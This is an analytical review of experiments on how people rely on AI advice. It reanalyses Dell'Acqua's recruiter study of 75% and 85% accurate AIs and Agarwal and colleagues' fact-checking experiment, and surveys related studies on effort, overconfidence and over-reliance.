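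In a set of 32 applications, these figures amount to about 23.1 correct decisions without AI, 24.1 with the 75% AI, 23.8 with the 85% AI and 27.1 with the near-perfect one. The gap between the two imperfect AIs is therefore about a third of one decision, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about half the time. The difference is clearer on the 10-point scale, though the p-value is still at or just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

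Compared with no AI, the 75% AI produced a statistically significant gain on both measures, but the 85% AI did not on either. The 85% AI's estimated gain was 2.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.6 to 4.8, so it may have helped as much as the 75% AI or not at all. Across the three AIs combined, having AI raised correct decisions by 5.9 points, mostly because of the near-perfect one.

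The follow rate was 21 percentage points higher with the 85% accurate AI than with the 75% accurate AI. If the catch and false override rates had stayed the same, the 10-point gain in accuracy could have raised the follow rate by at most 10 points, so recruiters with the better AI must have been more willing to accept its recommendations.

Recruiters with the near-perfect AI still overrode about 15 of every 100 recommendations, even though they had read that it was correct more than 99% of the time. Nearly all of these overrides were wrong, so the recruiters' accuracy was about 85%, the same as the rate at which they followed the AI.

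The two imperfect AIs differed most clearly in how long people took, and nearly all of that difference came from people with the weaker AI taking longer than those with no AI. People with the 85% AI or the near-perfect one were only slightly faster than those with no AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

With the 75% AI, the extra time fell from 12.5 seconds per résumé over the first 16 scored applications to 7.8 seconds over the last 16. Dell'Acqua suggests that recruiters may have tired but also learned to do the task more efficiently, since their accuracy held up.

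Even without AI, recruiters improved from 70.9% correct in the first half to 73.8% in the second. The advantage of having the weaker, 75% AI stayed about the same, at 3.3 points and then 3.1. Dell'Acqua nonetheless writes in the abstract that recruiters with this AI learned to work with it better and improved, and the HBS AI Institute repeats this, adding that they had learned the AI's weaknesses. In his results section, he calls the differences between the two halves minimal.

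### Did following the better AI lower accuracy?

Dell'Acqua also tried to estimate how following the AI affected accuracy. Recruiters who followed it often might differ in skill or care from those who followed it rarely, so he used instrumental variables, which rely only on the differences in following that random assignment produced. Because the 85% AI led recruiters to follow it more, he could test whether accuracy fell as following increased.

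He estimates that going from never following the AI to always following it would lower the score by 1.08 points on the 10-point scale (p-value between 0.05 and 0.10). For correct decisions, the estimated loss is 4.1 points, which could easily be due to chance. He takes these estimates as support for his theory that recruiters with the better AI did worse because they relied on it more.

The estimates come mostly from figures already in the table. Recruiters with the 85% AI scored 0.21 points lower on the 10-point scale and followed the AI 21 percentage points more often. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a loss of about 1 point from following the AI. This calculation attributes the whole accuracy gap to following, assuming that the choice of AI affected accuracy in no other way. But the two groups also differed in how much time they spent and in the quality of the recommendations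 they received.

### Experienced and inexperienced recruiters

After the task, recruiters filled in a questionnaire about their background and their experience of the work. Dell'Acqua classed them as highly experienced if they agreed or strongly agreed that they had considerable experience in recruiting, as 72% did. He also split them by whether they had worked with AI advice in recruiting before, which 30% had.

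Among highly experienced recruiters, the 75% AI raised correct decisions by 3.1 points and the 85% AI by 1.0. Among the rest, the gains were 0.4 and 2.5 points. The results split similarly by previous experience with AI advice. Recruiters who had it gained 4.6 points from the 75% AI and 0.6 from the 85% AI, while those without it gained 1.9 and 2.3. With the 75% AI, recruiters who had previous experience with AI advice also slowed down more, spending 16 more seconds on each résumé, compared with 7 more among the others.

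Dell'Acqua concludes that the weaker AI's advantage came from experienced recruiters. He argues that they are more willing to think for themselves, which helps when the AI is often wrong and hurts when it is always right. The results with the near-perfect AI offer some support for this, because every departure from its advice was a mistake. With that AI, recruiters with high recruiting experience were correct about 84% of the time, compared with about 87% for less experienced recruiters. The gap was wider for experience with AI advice, with the more experienced correct about 81% of the time and the less experienced about 86%.

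He doesn't report how often recruiters at each experience level followed the two imperfect AIs, so it isn't known whether the experienced recruiters overrode them more often. Only 49 recruiters in the analysis had little recruiting experience and only 47 had used AI advice before, which leaves about a dozen in each group for each kind of AI. He also doesn't test whether the difference between experienced and inexperienced recruiters is statistically significant.

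### How Dell'Acqua interprets the results

Dell'Acqua sees the results as evidence that people "fall asleep at the wheel". He argues that the 85% AI still needed a human to correct it, but recruiters using it didn't put in the time, while those with the 75% AI stayed alert. He states without qualification in the abstract that recruiters with the better AI were less accurate, but only the 10-point scale gives that claim much statistical support.

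He concludes that the most accurate AI isn't necessarily the best one to pair with a person. He says this holds in some settings, depending on the effort, learning and skills of the people involved. It doesn't apply to an AI that is never wrong; in that case, he thinks the human should leave the task to the machine. He included the near-perfect AI as a benchmark.

He compares the finding to other cases in which people decide better with less information. Orchestras that auditioned musicians behind a screen judged them with less bias, and employers who can't see applicants' names may pay more attention to the relevant parts of a résumé. He suggests that a less precise recommendation can likewise push a recruiter to look at the application itself. He also offers the results as one possible reason why AI has done less for productivity than people would expect from its technical progress.

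For employers, Dell'Acqua recommends "custom AI" designed to keep people engaged. The HBS AI Institute stresses that he does not simply tell organisations to deploy worse models, and it suggests alternatives such as flagging borderline cases or asking people to engage with a case before they see the recommendation. However, he writes that skilled workers may benefit from a weaker AI that keeps them awake "by potentially performing suboptimally". He also thinks that stronger incentives or a more engaging task might reduce the problem. The experiment tested none of these remedies, since the recruiters differed only in which AI they had and how he described it.

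### Publication

No journal appears to have published the study. It has circulated since 2022 as a working paper from Harvard's Laboratory for Innovation Science, and the HBS AI Institute still cited that version in 2026. The experiment also appears to form the third chapter of Dell'Acqua's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (2022), which Columbia University put online that August. Collins examined the working paper in December 2024 but could not compare Dell'Acqua's reported analyses with the registered plan, which was still under embargo.

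## What the recruiter results do and do not establish

Dell'Acqua's main claim is that recruiters with the 85% AI were less accurate than recruiters with the 75% AI. The gap in correct decisions was one percentage point. The published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about four points in favour of the weaker AI to about two points in favour of the better one, so we can't tell which AI led to more correct decisions. But the interval does suggest that recruiters probably gained no more than two points from the better AI, even though it was ten points more accurate.

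Recruiters with the weaker AI have a clearer lead on the 10-point scale, 0.21 points, but most of it comes from confidence. Getting one more decision in a hundred right can add at most 0.09 points to the average score, because the scale runs from 1 to 10. The rest must come from how sure the recruiters were of their answers. Those with the weaker AI may have been better at telling which of their decisions were right, or they may just have felt more confident. For someone who is right three times in four, moving every answer up one step of confidence adds half a point to the average, so a quarter of a step would explain that difference. Dell'Acqua doesn't report confidence separately, and a client who receives only a list of people to interview wouldn't benefit from the recruiter's confidence.

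Collins understood the registered plan to emphasise the confidence-weighted score, which would mean that Dell'Acqua didn't choose that measure after seeing the results. However, Dell'Acqua registered two measures of accuracy, and the simplest correction for testing both lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025. The p-values on the 10-point scale were 0.06 and 0.05, both above the corrected threshold.

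Popular accounts claim more than these results support. Recruiters with the better AI did slightly better on average than those with none (74.4% correct against 72.3%, and 7.16 against 7.08 on the 10-point scale), though the differences could be due to chance. Mollick writes that they did worse. Their accuracy also rose from about 72.8% in the first half of the scored applications to 76.3% in the second, slightly more than in the group with the weaker AI, although he writes that they didn't improve over time. The experiment didn't measure whether they became less skilled in their own judgement, as he claims, because nobody judged applicants without AI after working with it.

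Experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had the near-perfect AI. With the 85% AI, recruiters with high recruiting experience gained less from the AI but started from a higher level, and they were still right more often than inexperienced ones, at about 74.2% against 72.4%. Retellings have also blurred this finding, starting with Dell'Acqua's own. He writes that experienced recruiters performed worse than inexperienced ones when they had higher-quality AI, and *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias in recruiting, repeats this as evidence of people falling asleep at the wheel.

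### Did effort fall?

The time recruiters spent fell only between the 75% accurate AI and the 85% accurate one. Recruiters with the 75% AI took about 50% longer than those with no AI, and those with an AI that was almost never wrong took as long as those with the 85% AI. Their effort, as measured by time, therefore did not fall steadily as the AI improved.

Dell'Acqua's model predicts that a recruiter with a perfect AI will not check any candidates. But recruiters who had read that their AI was right more than 99% of the time still opened about eight parts of each résumé, as many as recruiters without AI did.

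So the experiment gives little support to the idea that AI advice reduces effort below what people would put in alone, but much better support to the narrower claim that people spend less time with a good AI than with a mediocre one. The gap of about 11 seconds is large, its p-value is below 0.01, and it would survive a correction for the number of outcomes Dell'Acqua tested. A few long breaks could have raised the average for the weaker AI, but the slowdown appears in both halves of the task, which makes this explanation less likely. Collins, who doubts the accuracy result, is more optimistic about this one.

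It is less clear that the extra time helped. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), an experiment in which people judged images with AI advice, slower decisions tended to be less accurate. The extra time may likewise have done little for Dell'Acqua's recruiters. Even if the one-point advantage is real, it was expensive. Over 100 résumés, recruiters with the weaker AI would make one more correct decision but work about 19 minutes longer, which costs about $13 at their average rate.

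### Errors caught and good advice overridden

Dell'Acqua doesn't report how many of the AI's errors recruiters caught, or how much of its correct advice they overrode. His published figures are enough to work out both. Joint accuracy, as before, is A × (1 − f) + (1 − A) × c, where A is AI accuracy, f the false override rate and c the catch rate. A recruiter's decision matches the AI's recommendation when she accepts correct advice or misses an error, so:

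follow rate = A × (1 − f) + (1 − A) × (1 − c)

Subtracting the follow rate from joint accuracy removes f and leaves the catch rate:

c = 1/2 + (joint accuracy − follow rate) / (2 × (1 − A))

Putting c back into either equation gives f. The last three rows of the table come from this calculation, which treats the stated AI accuracies as exact.

| | 75% AI | 85% AI |
|---|---|---|
| Joint accuracy | 75.4% | 74.4% |
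| Follow rate | 53.1% | 73.9% |
| Catch rate | 95% | 52% |
| False override rate | 31% | 22% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 50% | 30% |

The near-perfect AI provides a check on the method. Recruiters had no errors to catch, so the follow rate and joint accuracy should be the same, and they nearly were, at 84.9% and 84.8%.

I would not take the 95% catch rate at face value, and neither should an employer. If we could, its fall to 52% would be the experiment's best evidence that a better AI makes people less vigilant.

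Recruiters without AI were right only 72.3% of the time. Those with the 75% accurate AI would have had to correctly judge 95% of the applicants that the AI got wrong, but only 69% of those it got right. At those rates, they would have been even more accurate with an AI that made more mistakes.

The follow rate is odd for the same reason. Someone who ignored the AI, and whose mistakes were independent of the AI's, would have matched its recommendations about 61% of the time. These recruiters matched them only 53% of the time.

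Several things could explain this. The weaker AI combined two middling programs and may have made mistakes that any recruiter could spot, although the instructions described its mistakes as close calls. Its accuracy on the 32 scored applications may also have been lower than 75%. If it was 70%, the catch rate falls to 87%. The AI's accuracy can't have been above about 77.7%, because the catch rate would then exceed 100%. Sampling error could also contribute, since each point of error in joint accuracy or the follow rate changes the catch rate by two points. Dell'Acqua could largely settle the matter by reporting how often recruiters without AI were right about the applicants that each AI got wrong.

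The figures for the 85% AI depend less on its exact accuracy. For any accuracy between 82% and 88%, the catch rate stays near 52% and the false override rate stays between 20% and 23%. Even so, a lower catch rate than with the weaker AI doesn't necessarily mean that recruiters made less effort. A better AI probably no longer makes the easy mistakes, and a careful reading of the résumé may not reveal those that remain.

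### Would the AI have done better alone?

Working alone, the 85% accurate AI would have matched the recruiters who had the near-perfect AI and beaten every other group. Collins concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. In his view, the problem was that the recruiters relied on the AI too little.

The breakdown supports him. The 85%-accurate AI makes about 4.8 mistakes in a set of 32 applications. Recruiters corrected about 2.5 of them but also changed about 5.9 correct answers to wrong ones. If they had caught every mistake but kept overriding good advice at the same rate, their accuracy would have been about 82%, still below the AI alone. They would have reached about 93% by leaving the good advice alone, even without catching any more mistakes.

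Trusting the AI too little is a different problem from putting in less effort. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, modelled a worker who divides limited time among projects and may misjudge how good her AI is. If she overrates it, a better AI can reduce her total output. If she underrates it, her output still rises as the AI improves, but more slowly than it should. The recruiters look more like the second case. Joint accuracy was 9.4 percentage points higher with the near-perfect AI than with the 75% accurate one, although the AI's own accuracy was about 25 points higher.

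People may override an AI they know to be good partly out of pride or concern for their reputation. In the image-judging experiment, a treatment designed to make people care about their image reduced how often they followed the AI by 4.5 percentage points. They replaced advice they knew was 85% accurate with their own answers, which were right only about 25% of the time. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had been told that more work might follow, so some may have worried that the client wouldn't need them again if they always agreed with the software, though he didn't test for this.

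The best reply to Collins is that the task left out most of what a recruiter might know and an AI might not. Recruiters judged a single skill from a few facts, with help from AIs built to predict that skill from the same kind of facts. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) proves that a person who rationally combines her evidence with the AI's will be more accurate than either alone, unless the AI's evidence already contains hers. The recruiter task comes close to that exception. In ordinary hiring, a recruiter might speak to the applicant or notice a résumé written to get past screening software, which is one of Dell'Acqua's own reasons for keeping people involved. The applicants in his experiment were survey respondents who had no reason to fool anyone.

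This limits Dell'Acqua's conclusion as well as Collins's. If recruiters had little to add, the experiment can't measure how much an employer loses when people with useful knowledge stop applying it. The same theoretical paper also shows that a more capable AI can make a team less accurate because of how the person combines the AI's evidence with her own. A drop in joint accuracy therefore would not by itself show that effort had fallen.

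### The instrumental-variable estimate

Dell'Acqua's instrumental-variable estimate, that following the AI more often lowered accuracy, can't fill this gap, because it counts the direct effect of better advice as an effect of following. In the earlier example of the invented recruiter with 100 résumés, suppose that AI accuracy rises from 80% to 90% while she behaves exactly as before, catching 40% of errors and overriding 5% of correct advice. The better advice alone raises her joint accuracy from 84% to 89.5% and her follow rate from 88% to 91.5%. The method divides the 5.5-point rise in accuracy by the 3.5-point rise in the follow rate and treats the result as the effect of following. This implies that always following the AI, rather than never following it, would raise her accuracy by 157 percentage points, which is impossible.

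Dell'Acqua's single ratio can't separate the effect of following the AI from the other effects of having a more accurate one. Better advice should have raised accuracy, which by itself would mean that the true harm from following is larger than he estimated. But recruiters with the 85% AI also spent less time on each résumé, and may have judged less well even when they didn't follow the AI. The ratio is also very imprecise for correct decisions, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 19 points to a gain of about 11.

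The estimate also cannot apply to recommendations in general. When there are only two options, someone who always follows an AI that is 85% accurate is right 85% of the time, and someone who never follows it is right 15% of the time. At best, the estimate describes the decisions in which recruiters followed the AI because it was more accurate and would otherwise have overridden it. In some of those decisions, a less accurate AI would have made a different recommendation.

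### The wording of the instructions

Collins's other main criticism is that the descriptions of the AIs differed in their praise as well as their percentages. He suspects that the recruiters responded to the praise rather than the percentages, because people tend not to react differently to numbers as close as 75% and 85%.

Differences in stated accuracy can matter when they are larger. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot deception with help from a model that was 87% accurate. Some of them read that its accuracy was about 70%, 60% or 50%. Trust in the model and people's own accuracy generally fell as the stated figure fell, even though the model was the same. But even a stated accuracy of 50%, no better than chance, increased trust compared with giving no figure, which suggests that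 people don't interpret these percentages very carefully. Collins's suspicion is therefore reasonable for a ten-point difference, though nobody has tested it on recruiters.

Recruiters' experience with the AI could also have influenced them more than the description of its accuracy. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022) cites earlier work in which statements about accuracy increased reliance, but seeing correct recommendations increased it more. Dell'Acqua's recruiters saw some correct recommendations during practice, but eight cases gave them little chance to tell the two AIs apart.

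Dell'Acqua's theory is about what people believe, and a recruiter could learn from either "very well" or "85%" that the AI is good. If the wording helped create that belief, it had an effect that the percentages were also meant to have. The wording is a more serious problem if it had some other effect. For example, a recruiter who reads that the company was "very pleased" with the candidates selected might conclude that her client wants her to agree with the AI, which is unrelated to whether checking is worthwhile.

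Collins proposes a simple test in which recruiters get the better AI with the weaker one's description, apart from the percentage. If the recruiters stayed alert, an employer could keep the better AI and describe it more modestly. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) uses a related design for lie detection, offering people AI advisers of inferior, average or superior accuracy and varying whether they know which kind they have. This separates the quality of the advice from what people know about it, which the recruiter experiment could not do.

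### Replication

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the recruiter experiment. Collins expects the difference in accuracy would not replicate, because the instructions differed only slightly and the p-value only just reached 0.05.

A replication of the accuracy result would need roughly 1,500 recruiters, instead of the original 81, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point difference in correct decisions between the two imperfect AIs. The difference in time is so much larger that a study of the original size should find it again.

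## Online experiments that vary the AI's accuracy or confidence

The recruiter experiment was too small to show whether a better AI changes joint accuracy by a percentage point or two. The larger fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues had 3,501 participants, and its second stage had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.4 percentage points. The researchers also recorded how hard people worked at every level of AI confidence. The data are from 2024, and the researchers revised their analysis in August 2026.

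### Design of the fact-checking experiment

Participants, who roughly matched the US adult population in age, sex and ethnicity, judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. About 65% of the statements were true. The screen showed the statement, the AI's estimate of the probability that it was true, a link to a Google search, and a slider on which participants entered their own estimate. Entering anything above 50% counted as judging the statement true. Participants could look up anything they liked. After each statement, they reported whether they had used an outside source and then saw the right answer.

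The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, without internet access. Agarwal and colleagues took the probability that the model assigned to "true" as its next word and adjusted it to match how often such statements were true. Someone who always chose the answer the AI rated more likely would have been right 73.3% of the time.

Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer and entered a $20 lottery, which they were more likely to win if their probability estimates were more accurate. Apart from the lottery, a check that always revealed the correct answer would be worth up to 17.5 cents when the AI's estimate was 50%, but less than 2 cents when it was 95%. The incentives therefore resembled those in the theoretical models.

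In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's estimate. Agarwal and colleagues used the results to choose five arrangements for the second stage, which they registered before it began in an amendment to their plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). In the second stage, 2,000 other people judged 40 statements each, eight under each arrangement in random order. The table gives the second-stage results, counting statements that the AI decided alone as taking no human time.

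| Arrangement | Correct | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides, no estimate shown | 68.9% | 48.3 |
| Person decides, exact estimate shown | 72.3% | 44.6 |
| Person decides, one of three rough estimates shown | 72.5% | 44.6 |
| AI decides when confident, person decides the rest without an estimate | 74.7% | 16.0 |
| AI decides when confident, person decides the rest with the exact estimate | 74.9% | 20.0 |

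### Less effort when the AI is confident

In the first stage, participants spent 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was undecided. Clicks on the search link and reported use of outside sources followed a similar pattern. The statements the AI was certain about may have been easier, which could explain some of the drop.

The second stage deals with this problem because people judged the same kinds of statements with and without the AI's estimate. The table shows how much their effort changed when they could see the estimate.

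| AI's estimate | Time | Reported use of an outside source | Clicks on the search link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | −4.4 seconds | −7.4 points | −3.9 points |
| 25% to 75% | −1.0 seconds | −2.9 points | −1.9 points |
| Above 75% | −7.0 seconds | −10.6 points | −8.0 points |
| All statements | −3.7 seconds | −6.4 points | −4.6 points |

Seeing an estimate above 75% saved people seven seconds, while seeing an uncertain estimate saved them only about one, which could be chance. Easier statements can't explain that pattern, so it is better evidence for the effort claim than the 40% figure. But seven seconds is only about 15% of the average time without estimates, and some of the 40% gap may still reflect the statements themselves.

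Agarwal and colleagues report that effort fell by 9% to 11% overall. In their figures, reported use of outside sources fell by 9% and clicks by 11%, but time spent fell by closer to 8%.

The evidence for an overall fall is weaker when different people are compared. Those who began the second stage with exact estimates took 57.8 seconds per statement over their first eight statements, and those who began without estimates took 57.6. With about 400 people in each group, the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a saving of 3.7 seconds. But people may have cut their effort mainly after trying the task both with and without estimates. Most employees have one AI system and nothing to compare it with, so the comparison between people is closer to their situation.

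### Why blurring the estimate did not help

If a confident AI makes people work less, an employer might hide or blur its confidence. Whether that would help depends on a curve that Agarwal and colleagues call V(x), the probability that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing an AI estimate of x. It reflects every way the person responds to the estimate, including working less. This V is unrelated to the checking time V in Lijo's model.

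| AI's estimate, x | Person's accuracy, V(x) | Accuracy of the AI's likelier answer |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

The curve is lowest when the AI is uncertain and rises towards both ends. It is also approximately convex, where convex means that a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below it.

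Suppose the AI's estimate is 57% for half of the statements and 81% for the other half. People who see the exact figures get 64% of the first half and 79% of the second half right, or 71.5% overall. If the AI instead displays the average, 69%, for every statement, it is still calibrated, but people get only 69% right. Their accuracy falls by 2.5 points because, on the 81% statements, having less information hurts them more than working harder helps.

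Dell'Acqua's model has a very different curve. If checking costs 0.2, the recruiter checks all the 57% cases and gets them right but accepts the 81% cases unchecked, so her overall accuracy is 90.5%. If the AI displays 69% for every case, she checks them all and is never wrong. Blurring helps her because her accuracy drops suddenly at the point where she stops checking.

We can't tell from theory alone which curve is right. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) mathematically analyzes advice that a person receives before gathering her own information. It shows that such advice can, in general, make final decisions worse, even when she responds in the way that suits her best.

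For fact-checkers, there was no statistical evidence that the curve departs from convexity (p = 0.96). The second stage also tested blurring directly. In one arrangement, people saw only one of three estimates: 24%, 57% or 81%. Their accuracy and effort were almost the same as with exact estimates, so this mild blurring didn't restore effort. Hiding the estimate altogether lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points. In the smaller comparison based on each person's first eight statements, people were 2.2 points more accurate with the three-level version than with exact estimates, a gap that chance could explain.

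In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), people made predictions from census and credit data. They were more accurate with an AI's prediction than without it, and slightly more accurate again when they could also see how uncertain that prediction was (p = 0.049). Response times suggested that the gain didn't come merely from people slowing down.

Agarwal and colleagues also used the first-stage data to calculate the effect of exaggerating the AI's confidence. Well-chosen exaggeration would give 74.7% accuracy if people took the figures at face value. Once people learned to discount them, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% that people achieved with unexaggerated figures.

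All these calculations assume that people respond only to the percentage they see, not to how the AI arrived at it or what else it might have displayed. The assumption worked well across the five arrangements, as every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. One of the largest errors was for accuracy without estimates, which was 68.9% rather than the predicted 67.3%.

### What the lost effort cost

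Joint accuracy rose when people could see the AI's estimates, but it might have risen further if they had kept working as hard. To find out how much accuracy people lost by working less hard, Agarwal and colleagues used the condition without AI estimates to work out how accurate people's own judgement was at each level of effort. They then calculated how accurate it would have been with the lower effort people made when they could see the estimates.

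People judging on their own evidence alone would have been right about 0.1 percentage points less often, a loss indistinguishable from zero. For statements that the AI rated below 25%, the loss was 2.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from almost nothing to about 5 points. For those it rated above 75%, where people cut their effort most, the estimated loss was only 0.3 points.

This calculation assumes that time, clicks and reported searches capture all the effort that affects accuracy. If people also concentrated less while working, the true loss would be larger. Agarwal and colleagues hadn't preregistered this part of the analysis, either.

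The automation results suggest that people were still doing too much on the statements where the AI was confident. When the AI decided every statement with an estimate below 33% or above 69%, joint accuracy rose by 2.6 points and people spent less than half as much time. People had been less accurate than the AI on those statements because they gave its estimate too little weight relative to their own judgement.

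Agarwal and colleagues traced this under-response to overconfidence. Participants were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true. The errors were worst among people who said they hadn't used outside sources. Someone who is wrongly sure of an answer has little reason to look it up, so overconfidence may also reduce checking, whatever the AI displays.

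A simple model shows how overconfidence leads people to reject good advice. Write s for the probability that a person would give on her own evidence and x for the AI's estimate. Her final probability p then follows:

log(p / (1−p)) = b × log(x / (1−x)) + c × log(s / (1−s))

If true and false statements are equally common and the two sources of evidence are independent, the best weights are 1 on the AI's estimate (b) and 1 on the person's own evidence (c). Agarwal and colleagues estimated that participants behaved as if b were 0.8 and c were 1.6. Suppose a person's own evidence suggests a 30% chance that a statement is true, and the AI's estimate is 80%. With equal weights, she would put the chance at 63% and call the statement true. With the participants' weights, she would put it at 44% and call the statement false.

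Using a more flexible version of this model, they calculated that correcting people's overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their underuse of the AI's evidence would raise it by 0.1. Ideal reasoning would raise it by 2.2 points in total. Overconfidence therefore reduced accuracy much more than reduced effort did.

### Why the recruiter results look different

Agarwal and colleagues found a 9% to 11% fall in effort when they compared AI with no AI. They contrast this with a fall of nearly 40% in Dell'Acqua's experiment, but that figure compares recruiters who had the 85% AI with those who had the 75% AI. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about 7% less time than those with no AI, which is close to the 8% for fact-checkers. The gap between Dell'Acqua's two AI groups also happens to match the 40% difference between certain and undecided estimates.

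However, the weaker AI made recruiters much slower than having no AI, while an uncertain estimate didn't slow fact-checkers down. Fact-checkers may have seen immediately that an estimate near 50% gave them little information, whereas recruiters may have had to puzzle over recommendations that were wrong a quarter of the time.

The accuracy results are harder to reconcile, because more informative estimates made fact-checkers more accurate, while a better AI had no detectable effect on recruiters' accuracy. Chance could explain much of this difference, since the confidence interval for recruiters' gain from using the 85% AI instead of no AI includes the 3.5 points that fact-checkers gained.

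The results for recruiters and fact-checkers may differ because of how much each group's information overlapped with the AI's. Recruiters saw much the same facts as their AI had used, while fact-checkers could find information that GPT-4o lacked. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Dreyfuss and Hoong in which the AI already had all of the person's information, and there a plain yes or no from the AI led to better decisions than its full estimate. Ease of checking probably isn't the explanation. Fact-checkers could search the internet, while recruiters had only the résumé, and in Dell'Acqua's model lost effort does the most damage when checking works well, so fact-checkers should have had more to lose.

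The participants also differed. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. They base this guess on a comparison of their participants with radiologists, and it doesn't explain why recruiters would spend less time with a better AI.

Perhaps the most important difference is that the AI's accuracy varied from statement to statement for fact-checkers but from person to person for recruiters. Fact-checkers could work less on a statement where the AI was 98% accurate and more on one where it was 52% accurate. A recruiter who knew only that her AI was usually right was as likely to cut effort on applications that needed it as on those that didn't. Fact-checkers also learned the right answer after every statement, while recruiters got no feedback while working through their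 32 scored applications.

This difference also limits what the fact-checking experiment can show about better AI. Agarwal and colleagues use V(x) to project how people would perform with newer models. This projection assumes that an estimate of 95% has the same effect whether the AI is rarely or nearly always that confident. People might stop checking after a hundred confident estimates in a row, but nobody in the experiment worked with an AI that was confident so often. To test the assumption, researchers would have to give different people AIs of different accuracy, and show only some of those people the AI's confidence in each case.

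### Other experiments that vary the AI's accuracy

Few online experiments both randomize the AI's accuracy and record effort. In Møller, Pierri and colleagues' *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), 917 people in the US and UK answered questions about short or long videos in three rounds. Some had only the videos, while others could also ask an AI with access to the videos. For some of the people with AI, it switched without warning to plausible but false answers in the last round.

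In the last round, people whose AI stayed truthful spent 15% less time than the video-only group with short videos and 37% less with long ones. People with the false AI spent 1.5% more time than the video-only group with short videos and 24% less with long ones. If these percentages are all shares of the video-only group's time, people with the truthful AI spent about 16% less time than those with the false one on short videos and 17% less on long ones. People with the truthful AI were also less likely to ask the AI and then check its answer against the video.

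The extra checking wasn't nearly enough. Among people who didn't watch the relevant part of the video, only about 20% of answers were correct once the AI's answers became false, yet their confidence stayed almost as high as before. Møller and colleagues describe a similar result from Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment on text search, in which people with an AI worked faster and did about as well when it was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong.

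The table sets these effects beside those from the fact-checking and recruiter experiments.

| Experiment | Comparison | Measure | Difference in effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | AI certain a statement is true, against undecided | Time | about −40% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Estimate shown, against hidden | Time | −8% |
| | | Reported use of outside sources | −9% |
| | | Clicks on the search link | −11% |
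| Agarwal and colleagues | Estimate shown, against hidden, first eight statements only | Time | none detected |
| Dell'Acqua | 85% AI, against 75% AI | Time | −38% |
| Dell'Acqua | 85% AI, against no AI | Time | −7%, could be chance |
| Møller and colleagues | Truthful AI, against false AI, short videos | Time | −16% |
| | | Share of answers checked against the video after asking the AI | 7.9%, against 15.7% |
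| Møller and colleagues | Truthful AI, against false AI, long videos | Time | −17% |
| | | Share of answers checked against the video after asking the AI | 9.9%, against 13.8% |

Wherever effort differed detectably, it was lower with the more accurate or more confident AI. But the video experiment tested an extreme case, an AI that answered nearly everything wrongly. Some of its errors would have been noticeable, so people may have checked because a particular answer looked odd, not because they had formed a view of the AI's general accuracy.

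Most other experiments record whether people accept the AI's answers, not how hard they work. They can still show what people need to know before they adjust their effort. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had people discuss reasoning questions with an assistant that was always right, right half the time or always wrong, without telling them which. After four of these conversations, a fifth tested how far people would follow the assistant's advice.

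When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people didn't respond to accuracy. If people can't tell that an assistant has become more accurate, they have no reason to check its answers less.

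Jones and colleagues also found that people tended to rely heavily on the AI at first and cut back only after seeing mistakes, rather than gradually coming to trust a good assistant. The recruiters' times fit this pattern, since the weaker AI, not the stronger one, changed how long they took. In both cases, a bad AI may raise effort more than a good one lowers it. The fact-checkers' results fit less well, because confident estimates reduced their effort below its level without AI.

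*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three registered experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer and an AI that was sometimes wrong. Kyle Orland reported in Ars Technica that people accepted the AI's wrong answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time. Shaw and Nave call adopting the AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". People performed much better when the AI was accurate than when it was faulty. The difference was 0.81 on a standard scale for comparing proportions, about the same as a rise from 50% to 86%. These results are good evidence that people rely on wrong answers, but they don't show that people would scrutinise a less accurate AI more closely.

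Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, came closer to the recruiter design. They told 140 participants that their AI was either 65% or 90% accurate at sorting news items into categories, a task on which people alone scored about 80%. They also asked how mentally demanding the work was, but they compared three ways of presenting the AI's help at each level of accuracy and didn't report whether participants found the work less demanding with the 90% AI than with the 65% AI.

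With the 90% accurate AI, people made the most accurate decisions when it gave a direct recommendation. With the 65% accurate AI, they tended to do better when it gave evidence for and against each option without recommending one, although the advantage over a direct recommendation wasn't statistically significant. An employer with a mediocre AI might therefore gain more from changing how it presents advice than from worrying about its accuracy. But the experiment is small, and the 90% accurate AI made only two mistakes in its 20 items, which gives very little basis for judging over-reliance.

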